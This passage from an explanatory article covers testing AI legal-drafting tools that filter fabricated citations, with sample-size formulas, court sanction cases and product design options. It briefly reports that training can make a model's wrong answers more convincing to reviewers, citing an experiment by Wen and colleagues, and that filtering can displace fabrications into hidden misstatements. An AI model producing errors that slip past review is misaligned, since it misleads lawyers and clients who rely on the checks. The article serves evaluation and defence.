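Testers should plant the same few misstatements in both sets of drafts. These count toward the detection rate but not toward the system's own error rate, and they help explain any drop in detection. If reviewers catch fewer of the planted misstatements in filtered drafts, they are reading less carefully. If they catch the planted ones as often as before but miss more of the model's own, the model's misstatements have become more convincing, as wrong answers did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

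Planting fabricated citations in the filtered drafts would spoil the comparison by restoring the warning that the filter removed. Planting too many misstatements would also distort it, because people may search harder when errors are common.

Reviewers should correct the errors they find, and the experts should then label the corrected text. In the worked example, the reviewer catches 57 of the 60 fabrications in the unfiltered drafts. Suppose the reviewer corrects one in ten of these by deleting only the citation, and half of the sentences left in place are false. About three false statements then remain, in addition to the three fabrications the reviewer missed. A test that ended when the reviewer marked the errors would not count these statements, so it would make the unfiltered drafts look safer than they are.

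### How many claims the test needs

Suppose misstatements rise from 4% of cited claims to 6%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, called the test's power, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. If *a* is the rate before and *b* the rate after, then

> claims needed per version = 7.85 × [a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

The 7.85 comes from those two standards. For 4% and 6%, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 claims per version.

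The formula treats every claim as independent, but claims in the same draft share a question and a set of search results, so errors tend to occur together. To allow for this, multiply the result by

> 1 + (claims per draft − 1) × correlation between claims in the same draft

With 20 claims per draft and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each version needs about 3,630 claims in 180 drafts. At a correlation of 0.1, each needs about 5,400 claims in 270 drafts. Using the same questions for both versions reduces these numbers somewhat, because a hard question is hard for both. A small pilot can estimate both the correlation and this reduction.

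At ten minutes per claim, experts would need about 1,200 hours to check 3,630 claims from each of the two versions, and the test would still be too small to detect some harmful changes. For the reviewer in the worked example, the filter does net harm once misstatements rise by just over 4 per 1,000. Detecting a rise that small from totals alone would take about 37,000 claims per version, even if every claim were independent. If a test of 1,860 claims per version found no difference, the true increase could still be as high as 13 per 1,000.

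Tracing the removed fabrications takes much less work. At the rates in the example, 1,860 unfiltered claims contain about 108 fabrications that the filter removes. An existence check finds them automatically, and experts can read all the replacements in 18 hours. If 19 of the replacements are misstatements, the true share is probably between 11% and 26%, which is above the break-even point of about 7%. The range would be somewhat wider if many of the fabrications came from the same drafts.

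That shortcut works only if the filter leaves the rest of the draft unchanged. A change in training can affect any claim, so testers still need the full comparison.

The reviewer test needs its own sample size calculation. To detect a drop from 41% to 30% in the share of misstatements that reviewers catch, as in the earlier example of loss of warning, reviewers need to see about 290 misstatements in each version. Twenty-five reviewers would provide 300 if each read drafts containing a total of 12. Some reviewers are much more careful than others, so it is better to add reviewers than to give each one more drafts.

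### What each result means

The table assumes that fabrications have fallen.

| What else changes | Interpretation | Undetected errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatements fall on the same questions | The system has become more accurate | Fall |
| Nothing | Change in mix | Fall slightly |
| Misstatements appear where fabrications used to be | Displacement | Rise if the share that returns exceeds the break-even point |
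| Reviewers catch fewer planted misstatements | Loss of warning | Rise if the extra misses outnumber the undetected fabrications that the filter removed |
| Drafts leave out more legal points | The system claims less | May fall while the advice gets worse |

Several of these can happen at once. A new model may state the law more accurately on easy questions but misuse more real cases on hard ones, so results for questions with no settled answer should be reported separately.

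Whether to keep the change depends on the total number of undetected errors and how much each type matters to the user. Displacement calls for a different filter or reward, while loss of warning calls for a change in what reviewers see or how they work. Testers should report the range of totals consistent with their data, which they can estimate by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions from the results. If that range includes a harmful increase, the test has not shown that the change is safe.

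### Corrections that left the law wrong

In three recent cases, lawyers who knew about errors in their briefs filed or proposed faulty corrections. These cases illustrate the danger but are not evidence about model training, because people made the edits.

The Delaware case described earlier, Leiske v. Kidd, was a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The corrected brief of January 28, 2026, came with a letter that blamed the failure to check citations on a paralegal's review. The defendants then listed the misrepresentations that remained. In a July 1 order, Will wrote that counsel had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis." The corrected brief still misused Perconti, a decision about using corporate funds for personal benefit. Will ordered the lawyer to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and to state whether he had read the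 opinions before filing the correction.

The sanctions opinion followed on November 13. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had used it to help draft and condense arguments, then left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. Condensing an argument can change what it says about a case, so checking the citation alone is not enough. Bureau of AI reports that the court found he had shown a lack of care.

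In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the defendants pointed them out, the lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled. In an opinion of December 12, 2025, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke found no evidence that the lawyer had verified the arguments in the amended briefing, "which continue to contain misstatements of law" (quoted in ABA Journal, *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*).

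The court struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Graebe's *Courts Are Losing Patience with AI Hallucinations* summarizes the ruling as saying that simply deleting fake citations after being caught is not "corrective action." NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* contrasts the case with another in Oregon, where a firm promptly acknowledged two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court.

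In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals dealt with a brief in which six of the nine cited cases were real but did not contain the quotations or rules attributed to them. After reading the other side's response, the lawyer asked to file an amended brief, which she described as correcting "the legal standard and citations." The amended brief also had problems, and the court refused it.

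The lawyer's side had to pay the opponent $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work. Most of that time went into answering the original brief, including searching for quotations that did not exist and rereading cases for rules they did not contain.

### A failed citation is a reason to check the claim

A failed lookup also casts doubt on the sentence the citation was supposed to support. A writer with a real source usually cites it, so an invented case suggests that the writer may have had none. The legal rule stated in that sentence may still be correct, but nothing in the draft shows that it is. Removing the citation leaves the rule unverified and takes away the clearest sign that someone needs to check it.

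The reviewer should therefore look for authority on the claim itself. For the sentence citing Harlow v. Denning, a search would find Harlow v. Brandt. A reviewer who only wanted a working citation could insert that case without reading the opinion and miss that it concerned six months, not three. The sentence about three months has to change, along with any later argument that relies on the three-month rule.

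Courts differ in how clearly they ask for a check that each source supports the claim it is cited for. If the same lawyer files the new brief in Williams, she must certify that she has read every source it cites and verified that each one exists. A lawyer could do both and still misread a case. In *Dorsey v Jones* (Wright, 2025), a Delaware magistrate ordered a more specific certification for text prepared with AI, stating that each citation is accurate and that "the authority stands for the cited provision."

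### What a product should do when a citation fails

A product can delete the citation, flag it, withdraw the whole claim, or log the failure for the reviewer. To compare these options, take the 58 fabrications the filter caught in the worked example, and suppose half the sentences citing them misstate the law.

| Response | What happens to the 29 false statements | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the citation | All 29 stay, with no source and no warning | The reader loses the clue |
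| Flag the citation and its sentence | All 29 stay, with a warning | Reviewing time, and false alarms |
| Withdraw the claim | All 29 go | 29 correct statements go too |
| Log the failure | Depends on the action that accompanies it | Someone has to read the log, and it may contain client information |

A filter that deletes only the citation can be worse than no filter. Without a filter, the reviewer would have missed about 3 of the 58 fabrications. With the citations gone, the reviewer would have to catch 90% of the unsourced false statements to miss no more than 3. If the reviewer caught only 30% of them, the same rate as for misstatements, about 20 would get through. Lawyers would need to be very suspicious of unsourced sentences to reach 90%.

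Flagging leaves the evidence visible, but at ten minutes each, the 58 flags would take nearly 10 hours to resolve. If gaps in the database also led the lookup to flag 5% of the other 942 citations, that would add 47 false alarms. The product can reduce these false alarms by searching a second database before flagging a citation. It should mark the whole sentence so that the lawyer does not just fix the reference.

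Withdrawing the claim is safer for people who cannot check the law themselves, such as a tenant using a public chatbot. But the tenant may not notice that anything is missing, so the product should add a short notice that it found no authority on three months of late rent. False alarms do more harm when the product withdraws claims than when it flags them, because each one removes a sound claim.

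A log should record the original sentence, the citation that failed and whatever replaced them. In a Justice Department case described by Brinsa, a government lawyer told a court that errors in a pleading came from a draft he had filed by mistake, but did not disclose that an AI platform had produced them. A log would have made the source of the errors easier to establish. It could also supply before-and-after pairs for testing the filter, although a publisher would need its customers' permission to read their drafts.

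A log that only the vendor sees does not help the reviewer. A notice at the top of the draft could list what the filter removed, for example three nonexistent cases, and identify the affected passages. This would give the reviewer some of the warning that the invented cases used to provide. Testers could check whether this works by adding the notice to half of the filtered drafts and comparing how many planted misstatements reviewers catch with and without it.

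For a lawyer's drafting tool, the best default is probably to flag the sentence and keep a log that the lawyer can open. The flag should stay until someone has changed or removed the sentence, or has read a source that supports it. If the tool clears the flag as soon as it confirms that the cited case exists, the lawyer can clear it by swapping in any real case.
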